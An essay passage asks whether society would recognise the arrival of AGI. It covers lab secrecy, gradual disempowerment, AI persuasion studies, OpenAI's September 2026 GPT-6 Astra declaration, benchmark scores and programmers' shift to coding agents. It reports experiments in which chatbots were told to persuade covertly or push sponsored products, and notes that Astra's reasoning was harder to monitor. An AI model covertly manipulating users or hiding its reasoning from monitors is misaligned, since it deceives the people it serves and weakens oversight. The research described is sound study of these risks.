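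Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings, since the companies had been saying much the same about themselves for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and he worries that some people are treating a possibility as the main forecast.

Even if Lifland and colleagues are right, the public might not notice much in 2027. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects a long delay before capable AI is widely used. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the time between the first AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it will be less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be less than ten. He therefore expects AI to spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, who expect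 it to take decades, but even a three-year delay would push most of the change past 2027.

### What gets models out of the laboratory

Competition is the most reliable force against secrecy, because a laboratory that holds back its best work loses customers to one that doesn't. It leads even OpenBrain to release a model, and in November 2026 it led to the public release of two record-level models in just over a week. But this works only while rivals are close. If one company's models speed up its research enough to put it far ahead, it can keep its best model for itself and still sell the best product on the market.

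Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a company can keep an ability from the public. They are some months behind the best commercial models, so a company that withholds an ability can expect a public version before very long. But the same lag leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. Six months amounts to 7 points on Epoch's index at the old rate and 14 at twice that rate.

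Leaks spread knowledge more than they spread models. Employees change jobs and talk to their housemates, so simple ideas don't stay secret for long. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the whole Agent-2 model in February, but this doesn't give the public access to it, since a government that steals a model has no reason to publish it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal at least the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trained one soon.

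Governments could require companies to report what they use internally, and the laboratories made some voluntary commitments to the White House in 2026. For now, as Mother Jones points out, outside researchers get access only if a company invites them, and critics doubt that METR can be a proper check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Sarma and colleagues would like laboratories to adopt a standard measure of how much of their research is done by AI, because the laboratories are best placed to know. They acknowledge that a company might not want to be the first to report this, since the figures could help its competitors or attract regulators. Without the figures, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, which are far less reliable.

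Released models are one such sign, but they were a poor one in 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the models that nobody outside the company could use.

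## The view that people hand over decisions without noticing

People could also miss the arrival of general AI while using it every day. In this view, they hand over one decision after another because AI makes each one slightly better or saves some time. When they want a decision back, they may no longer be able to make it themselves. This would not require a laboratory to hide anything or an AI to seize power.

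Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this might happen. They define disempowerment as people losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes to any meaningful degree. They think ordinary competition could cause this even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying coffee to explain why the economy gives people much of what they want without anyone planning it. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee whenever she likes, although hardly any of the farmers, shippers and baristas involved have ever thought about her. They work for money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy consists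 largely of people making things for other people.

People also influence institutions on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit alignment, where "alignment" means how far a system gives people what they want. The coffee is an example of implicit alignment, which exists because institutions need people's work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than explicit alignment, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

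A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Some governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have automated police that would never refuse an order to break up a protest. Culture depends on people too, because an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it damaged.

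AI would weaken these ties through choices that make sense to people at the time. A firm that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Students who expect AI to do the accounts by the time they qualify choose other subjects, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people who used to fund the state would then depend on it for their living. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

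The comparison with oil makes the mechanism believable but also shows that the outcome can vary. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. A country that wanted the same result with AI would have to secure its citizens' rights while it still needed their taxes.

### Richer, with less influence

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers get 60. Some decades later it produces 2,000 and workers get 120, so their pay has doubled but their share has fallen from 60 to 6 per cent. Firms that used to earn most of their money by selling to workers now earn it mainly from other automated firms, and have much less reason to care what workers want.

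Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they expect it to look like success. Public services improve, and crime and petty corruption fall. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to propose, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Pay would also be a poor warning, because in one simplified model they present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. In a more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and a family might have endless cheap entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

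Someone living through the early years would mostly notice better service. The tax office corrects her mistake overnight, the hospital's letters are easy to understand, and she spends fewer evenings on forms. Each year she makes fewer choices unaided, but she doesn't miss most of them and can't identify a day when she lost anything. These years would be hard to tell apart from Altman's gentle singularity. He expects people to find the change manageable, and in this account few people try to stop it because they do find it manageable.

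### A household's insurance

In an invented example, a couple with a house and a car get a renewal letter from their insurer quoting £1,140. The wife asks an AI agent for suggestions. It finds three cheaper policies and explains how they differ. She picks the second, because the cheapest insurer treated her sister badly after a flood, and saves £180.

By the third year, the agent makes the choice for her. It sends her a summary first. She reads it carefully once, skims it the next year, and then stops opening it because she has never disagreed with it.

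In the sixth year, she lets it change insurer at any time and negotiate with the insurers' own agents. It gets the price down to £700 by agreeing to a tracker in the car, a leak sensor under the sink and a larger excess. The policy is 90 pages long and changes every month, because only software reads it.

Four years later a pipe bursts while the couple are on holiday. The insurer's agent refuses 40 per cent of the claim because the sensor had been offline for nine days. Her own agent advises her to accept, and it is probably right. She wonders who agreed to the sensor clause and finds that she did, by giving her agent permission to negotiate. She thinks about going back to choosing her own policy, but insurers now charge a third more to people who apply without an agent, and she no longer knows what a normal policy contains.

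She gained something at every stage, and checking would hardly have been worth her time. If it took two hours a year and saved £15 on average, few people would bother. But if ten million households made the same sensible choice, they would lose £150 million a year between them, and insurers would learn that their customers weren't checking.

Whether she ends up worse off depends on whose interests the agent serves. Insurers no longer have to worry about customers who remember a sister's flood. But an agent that reads all 90 pages and knows every insurer's record on claims could be a much tougher customer than she was. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that faithfully represent people among their possible remedies. If the agent's maker takes commission from insurers, though, she has handed her decision to what is in effect a salesman.

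### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more disruptive version of the slow path in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls the catastrophe in most writing on AI, where a superintelligence suddenly takes over, "decisive". In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

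Her main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals get into people's homes through their smart mirrors and refrigerators, surveillance has made people careful about what they say, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it too weak to absorb a shock.

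This could happen on a small scale in a hospital. Suppose the hospital can run on paper records for five days when its computers fail, because enough of its nurses remember how. Ten years later, after those nurses have retired, it can manage only one day. A three-day failure would once have made for a difficult week, but now patients would die. Nobody decided to make the hospital fragile, and its waiting times may have improved over the same period.

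People in Kasirzadeh's scenario would notice a lot, including the scams, the job losses and the failures. They would be more likely to miss how these problems were connected, especially since she allows for partial recoveries along the way, which would make each problem look solved. There would also be a day when everything visibly went wrong, although most people would probably blame whatever happened that morning. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe might have no such day and, for a long time, no obvious harm.

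Her version is also easier to check. A hospital can switch off its computers for an afternoon to find out how fragile it is, but there is no easy way to test whether a government would still listen to people it no longer needed.

### The assumption that people stay passive

Kasirzadeh compares her scenario to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, though real frogs jump out. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks people would resist too. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

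In both accounts, people lose influence, institutions then serve them less well, and so they lose more influence. Jedlička calls this positive feedback and points out that the accounts leave out negative feedback, in which people see what is happening, organise, and slow it down or reverse it. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812; the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s; and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people try to win back a freedom they feel is under threat. He expects the result to differ between America, China and the European Union, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global.

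Jedlička is right that passivity is an assumption, and that Kulveit and colleagues give conflict little space. His historical examples support him less well. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Reactance also requires people to feel that they are losing something. The screenwriters knew what they might lose to AI, but the woman with the insurance thought she was saving £440 a year.

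He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. Until then, daily life would be much the same in his scenario as in the gradual ones.

The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a tax revolt only while the state needs the tax. People therefore have the most power to resist at the beginning, when they have the least reason to, and by the time the loss is obvious, refusing to cooperate may no longer inconvenience anyone. Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" suggests that people could act sooner. He means an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, possibly before it exists, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The screenwriters acted early, going on strike when AI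 still wrote poor scripts.

### Voters, courts and customers

A simpler reply to the gradual accounts is that people complain. Customers leave companies that treat them badly, voters remove governments, and a judge can make an insurer explain why it refused a claim. Many people are also aware of the general danger. In one poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

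The American midterm elections of November 2026 give this reply only weak support. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the vote, campaigns spent over $187 million promoting close to 300 ads made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. He won, and voters may have seen many of the ads as manipulative. But polls had already predicted a Democratic landslide, so we can't infer much from the result about the ads' effect. Ads like the one about Talarico are also easier to notice than most political influence.

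People can't object to hidden influence until they discover it. *How Far Did They Go?* examines an experiment in which unidentified researchers let AI accounts argue with people on Reddit, a discussion site, without telling them. The researchers stopped after people found out and a backlash followed.

Rules on disclosure can therefore help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment in which a chatbot argued for a policy over two to six exchanges. Some participants first saw its instructions, including the one to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. Courts are limited because they act only when someone sues, and a person who doesn't know she has lost £15 won't sue.

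### What covert argument does to opinions

AI can persuade people when it openly tries to. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that in the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to give more money to charity. But Tadepalli objects that there is no evidence that AI has such effects outside experiments.

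Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

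This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could change its users' political views within a couple of months without their noticing. Someone who asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets is unlikely to discuss economic policy with it.

The experiment leaves more room for doubt about years of influence. If every eight weeks added another full point, the total would be 6.5 points after a year. But opinions tend to drift back. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments about half the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States. If covert influence faded at the British rate, about a quarter of each point would survive the next eight weeks, and the total would level off at

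1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.3 points

The truth could lie outside this range, because people might trust an assistant or AI companion they had used for years more than a chatbot in a study.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Campaigns have found these conversations hard to start. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a firm whose 3 million text messages led to about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 messages. Even if each conversation moved opinion by 21 points, the average effect per message would be only a quarter of a point. By this rough measure, covert argument could have a larger total effect, because it reaches everyone who uses the chatbot. A one-point shift is small but could decide a close election.

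The experiment also measured opinions, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions. An agent that chooses someone's insurance doesn't have to change that person's mind about anything. Experiments on choices have found much larger effects. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them.

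*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) is the closest parallel to the insurance case. Participants chose between two investment funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it recommended that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it recommended the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants believed it came from a bank and knew the bank had an interest in their choice.

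Disclosure weakened the political chatbot's influence in Britain but not this one's, perhaps because people have their own views on policy but know little about the funds they are comparing. Most people probably know even less about insurance. Once an agent negotiates by itself, the household sees no recommendation, so there would be nowhere to put a warning label.

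## Would people recognise the moment? The declaration of September 2026

In September 2026, two people with unusually good access to the best AI said within four days of each other that AGI was here. One was the president of the company that had built the model in question, and the other runs the company that supplied the chips. If the arrival of AGI is an event people can recognise, this was a good opportunity to do so.

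OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day see Astra as the first AGI. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Most users couldn't judge Astra for themselves because they didn't have access to it. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers had to wait some days. The delay was partly because of Astra's hacking ability and partly because OpenAI needed time to find enough computing power for "a very large model", as a spokesperson told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI had not said when free ChatGPT users would get it.

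OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. According to Information Age, he thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but that declaring it would have no significance. In January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that August he no longer found the term useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

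On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had said much the same in March, when his test was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion, which he didn't mention in September. On a recent earnings call he had called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports.

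In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said people at OpenAI initially expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. Brockman had seen every model OpenAI ever made, most of them months before the public, and still couldn't say which one was AGI, so outsiders are unlikely to do better.

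### The contract that once needed a date

Until April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft required someone to decide when AGI had arrived. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of experts verified AGI. Under an earlier contract, from 2023, the test was reportedly whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

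On 27 April 2026 the two companies changed the terms again. OpenAI now pays the same percentage until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman confirmed it at the launch. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

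The old clause would have made the arrival of AGI an event, at least on paper, because a panel of experts would have had to give an answer on a particular day. OpenAI stood to gain money if the panel said yes, and Microsoft if it said no, so each had a reason to produce evidence. Now that the clause is gone, anyone at OpenAI can welcome the AGI era at a press briefing with no consequences. Such a statement therefore deserves less weight than the panel's answer would have.

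Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports a gap of 129 days between the new contract and Brockman's welcome, and sensibly does not infer a motive from the dates. The new contract is enough to explain the timing, because before April a casual remark about AGI might have led to a commercial dispute, and afterwards that risk was gone. Still, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had something to gain from the declaration. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

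### Two scores on the same test

The launch's most quoted number came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and then win. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and people can solve all of them. Many people thought this test came closer than others to measuring general intelligence because a model has to learn something new, whereas on most tests it can get a long way on what it has read.

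According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that uses OpenAI's own tools, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The table gives some of the results for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning too |
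|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with its reasoning set to "none" and its memory intact than at full effort with only its notes. Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had taken the test in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. In the standard setup Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

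The higher score seems to me a fairer comparison between Astra and people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes. With its reasoning kept, Astra at the maximum setting also used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. People are still far cheaper, though. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for more than 1,000 attempts by human players, including bonuses.

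ARC Prize calls the result a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do.

### Did Astra meet anyone's definition?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The candidates include the Turing test, the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and an employment test of whether a machine could do ordinary people's jobs. Nobody had given Astra most of these tests. For the Turing test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT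 models.

A newer proposal, by Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, lists ten very different tasks and treats eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester, a consultancy that accepts the AGI label for Astra, objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. It has a point about the screenplay, since nearly all well-educated adults would fail that task. At the other extreme, Walsh offered to eat his hat if an eight-year-old couldn't beat Astra at something trivial. A child probably could, because AI's abilities are uneven, but the same could be true of a system that had replaced half the country's accountants.

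The definition in OpenAI's charter is easier to check, since it is about economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can complete a whole workflow. Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on AutomationBench. This is fast progress, but it falls well short of the charter's definition. Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. A good score on GDPval would not have shown much about whether Astra met the definition, because the test uses single assignments rather than the months of work a job involves.

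Not every general measure showed a jump. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 points on its intelligence index, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's index, by contrast, Astra held the record until November. Anyone who trusted the Artificial Analysis index would have to say that the AGI era had begun with an earlier model from a different company, which nobody had hailed as AGI.

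September was a poor test of the view that AI arrives suddenly as a remote colleague. Supporters of that view expect a jump once a model is dependable enough for firms to stop checking its work. A model that fails more than half of its workflows is not that dependable, so they can fairly say the jump is still to come. September was a better test of whether insiders would recognise AGI when they saw it, and the answer was mostly no.

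### Other people's dates

Others had put the arrival earlier. In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They argued that people set a higher bar for machines than for one another. We call people generally intelligent even though no one is good at everything or free of silly mistakes, and by that standard, they thought, the best language models already qualified.

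Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of AGI even earlier. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig wrote that it was already here, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. He told Musser that "general" and "superhuman" are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. By contrast, Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

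Learning is a weak point in the comparison with people. Someone who knows no chemistry can take a course, so her ignorance doesn't count against her general intelligence, but a language model's internal settings stay fixed after training. When Stratechery's interviewer raised a version of this objection, Brockman said that written notes had gone "unreasonably far". He considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing itself or by writing things down, as long as it adapts to its user. Notes have gone far, but Astra's two scores suggest that they still lose something even within a single short game, and a bookkeeper's assistant would have to carry what it learned from one year to the next.

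Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, is the most sceptical. She told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by, and that a high test score shows only that the model is good at the test. If she is right, more testing would not have justified the declaration. Brockman, the San Diego group and Agüera y Arcas could agree on all the facts about the models and still give dates for AGI three years apart.

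### Milestones that passed quietly

Altman's usual example of a milestone that passed quietly is the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a proper version of it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A judge who guessed would choose the machine half the time. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who uses internet slang, 73 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

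By the time this study came out, hundreds of millions of people had been chatting with AI for more than two years, so they were already used to it and learned little from the result. The result was also easy to dismiss, since the model needed instructions to act human and the judges had only five minutes.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain away. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mathematicians will remember 2026 as the year their subject changed, but a bus driver would have had no reason to notice even if all 100 problems had been resolved.

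One of these results came within days of the AGI declarations. OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to check it. So OpenAI already had a better model while the public argued over whether Astra was AGI. OpenBrain is in a similar position in *AI 2027*, except that it tells only some government officials about its better model, while OpenAI
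told the public.

Many people would say AI arrived with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but its makers thought of the launch mostly as a rehearsal. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and was sure it would change the world. The company released ChatGPT, with an older model, to get its servers ready for GPT-4. It had about 200 testers for the early version and had to pay them to use it. After the launch, so many people tried ChatGPT that every system broke, including the login page.

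The moment had come in August for people inside OpenAI, in their first week with GPT-4, and in November for everyone else, with a worse model that anyone could use for free. This suggests that people recognise a product they can try much more readily than an ability they read about. Astra was close to the opposite case, a stronger model that most people couldn't try on the day they heard about it. Even those who could might have seen little difference if they asked simple questions, such as how long to boil an egg. Brockman concedes that people who use chat in place of a search engine may not directly benefit from a more intelligent model.

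### What investors made of it

Investors are a useful check on what people say, because they have money at stake and respond within hours. They treated the launch as news about which company was ahead. American markets were closed on Monday 7 September for Labor Day. On Tuesday, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 per cent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the gains went to companies that depend on OpenAI because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year.

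Shares are a poor guide to AGI in any case. The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb is that a percentage point of growth adds about a point to the rate, which amounts to setting θ at 1. With ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11.

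The same reasoning shows why AGI could make a share price fall. In the simplest model, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the dividend's growth rate. If the dividend is $5, the interest rate is 7 per cent and dividends grow at 2 per cent, the share is worth $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100. Suppose AGI adds five percentage points to the growth of the economy, and so five to the interest rate. If the company's dividends also grow five points faster, its shares are still worth $100. If they grow only three points faster, the price falls to $5 ÷ 0.07, or about $71, even though dividends are growing faster than before.

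Astra hardly moved real interest rates. They had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but they were still far below what he would expect before explosive economic growth. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that long-term government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases. He takes this to mean that investors have usually been a little disappointed.

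This is decent evidence that investors did not expect Astra to transform the economy soon, but much weaker evidence about whether Astra was AGI. An investor could agree with Brockman, but also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that firms take decades to reorganise, and so have no reason to sell bonds. Markets can also react late. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

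### The declaration and the break-in

Much of the alarm in September was about the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't all be read as a reaction to the AGI era. According to Fortune, some people called the break-in a marketing stunt and others panicked. Axios reports that worries about the pace of AI have grown louder since then, and the coverage of Astra's launch dealt with both subjects at once.

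After the break-in, OpenAI delayed Astra, isolated its training systems further and added more monitoring. Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. "We're in a different league now," he recalled thinking. Two days before the launch, he had said that a declaration of AGI would have no significance. Judging by the following week, he was about right, as the declaration led to little more than an argument over the term and a one-day gain for CoreWeave.

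The launch itself also gave people reason to worry. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and called the decline serious. On the same Sunday that Huang celebrated, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Someone who became frightened that weekend may have been reacting to Pachocki, Brockman or the events of July, and probably couldn't have said which.

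An opinion poll could separate these only by asking about each one, and answers to a question about AGI would be hard to interpret. If Todd is right that about one person in ten knows what the letters stand for, most people who answered yes or no would be guessing what the question meant. It is more useful to ask what people expect AI to do. Halperin helped run a survey of several groups, from the general public to AI researchers, and most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. That would shorten the time the economy takes to double from about 35 years to 28. The difference would be large over a working life but too gradual for anyone to notice in a single month.

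In OpenAI's launch-day video, Astra booked a tennis court. The technology writer M. G. Siegler predicted that day that nothing would change overnight. He also thought the declaration would feed the backlash against AI, because people would compare the announcement with their own lives. He asked why, if AGI had arrived, his computer couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

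## Does work change as fast as the technology?

Programmers were the first to work with capable AI agents every day, and by late 2026 many had done so for about a year. Their experience shows what happens to a job when AI learns to do its main task. Many changed their way of working within months, but the amount of finished software grew much more slowly, and national statistics hardly show a difference.

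### Why programming came first

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) point out in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that code is text that follows strict rules, and that there is a great deal of it to train a model on. A computer can also check much of the work. For example, a test for billing software can enter invoices for £40 and £60 and check that the total is £100. An agent can run hundreds of such tests, see which ones fail and try again without asking anyone.

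Willison calls a thorough set of tests "a massive unlock" for coding agents. His example is software that hundreds of people had improved over 20 years. It had 974 tests, so an agent could try many ideas and discard any that broke something. The software's benchmark scores improved by 53 per cent.

Programmers also already kept a record of every change. They save their work in commits, small bundles of changes that they can reverse later. When the work is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can review it before it is merged into the shared program. The team periodically packages the program as a release. A firm can give an agent more freedom with its code than with its bank account because a bad commit is much easier to undo than a bad payment.

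Researchers can use these records to count what programmers do, so they have much better evidence about programmers than about lawyers or accountants. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other work, where AI is less advanced.

### What a programmer's day became

Simon Willison dates the change to November 2025, when "the coding agents got good", according to *Link* (2026), a summary of one of his talks. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) recounts that Karpathy called the excitement about agents exaggerated that October, but by January he described a phase shift.

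In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career*, Chris Wellons (2026) reports that he changed jobs in February 2026, partly to join a company that encouraged AI, and that by March he no longer wrote any code at work. He still reads a lot of code, but he feels like a manager again. One agent worked on a problem for about 12 hours while he slept, and solved it.

In his spare time, Wellons used AI to rebuild an old programming tool in about four days. One AI wrote tests based on the original program, and another wrote a new program to pass them. After the first day, he mostly looked for things the tests had missed. He hasn't read most of the code.

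Other programmers give similar accounts. In *I no longer write code anymore*, Brody says he uses an agent even to change a single word, because he might forget a detail if he did it by hand. Willison (2025) quotes Obie Fernandez, an experienced programmer who now feels that typing code wastes his time. In *How I code going into 2026*, Olshansky says he used to lead five senior engineers and now mostly works with seven agents. He attributes the team cuts to cost and a change of direction, and says he would hire all five again, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed to the cuts.

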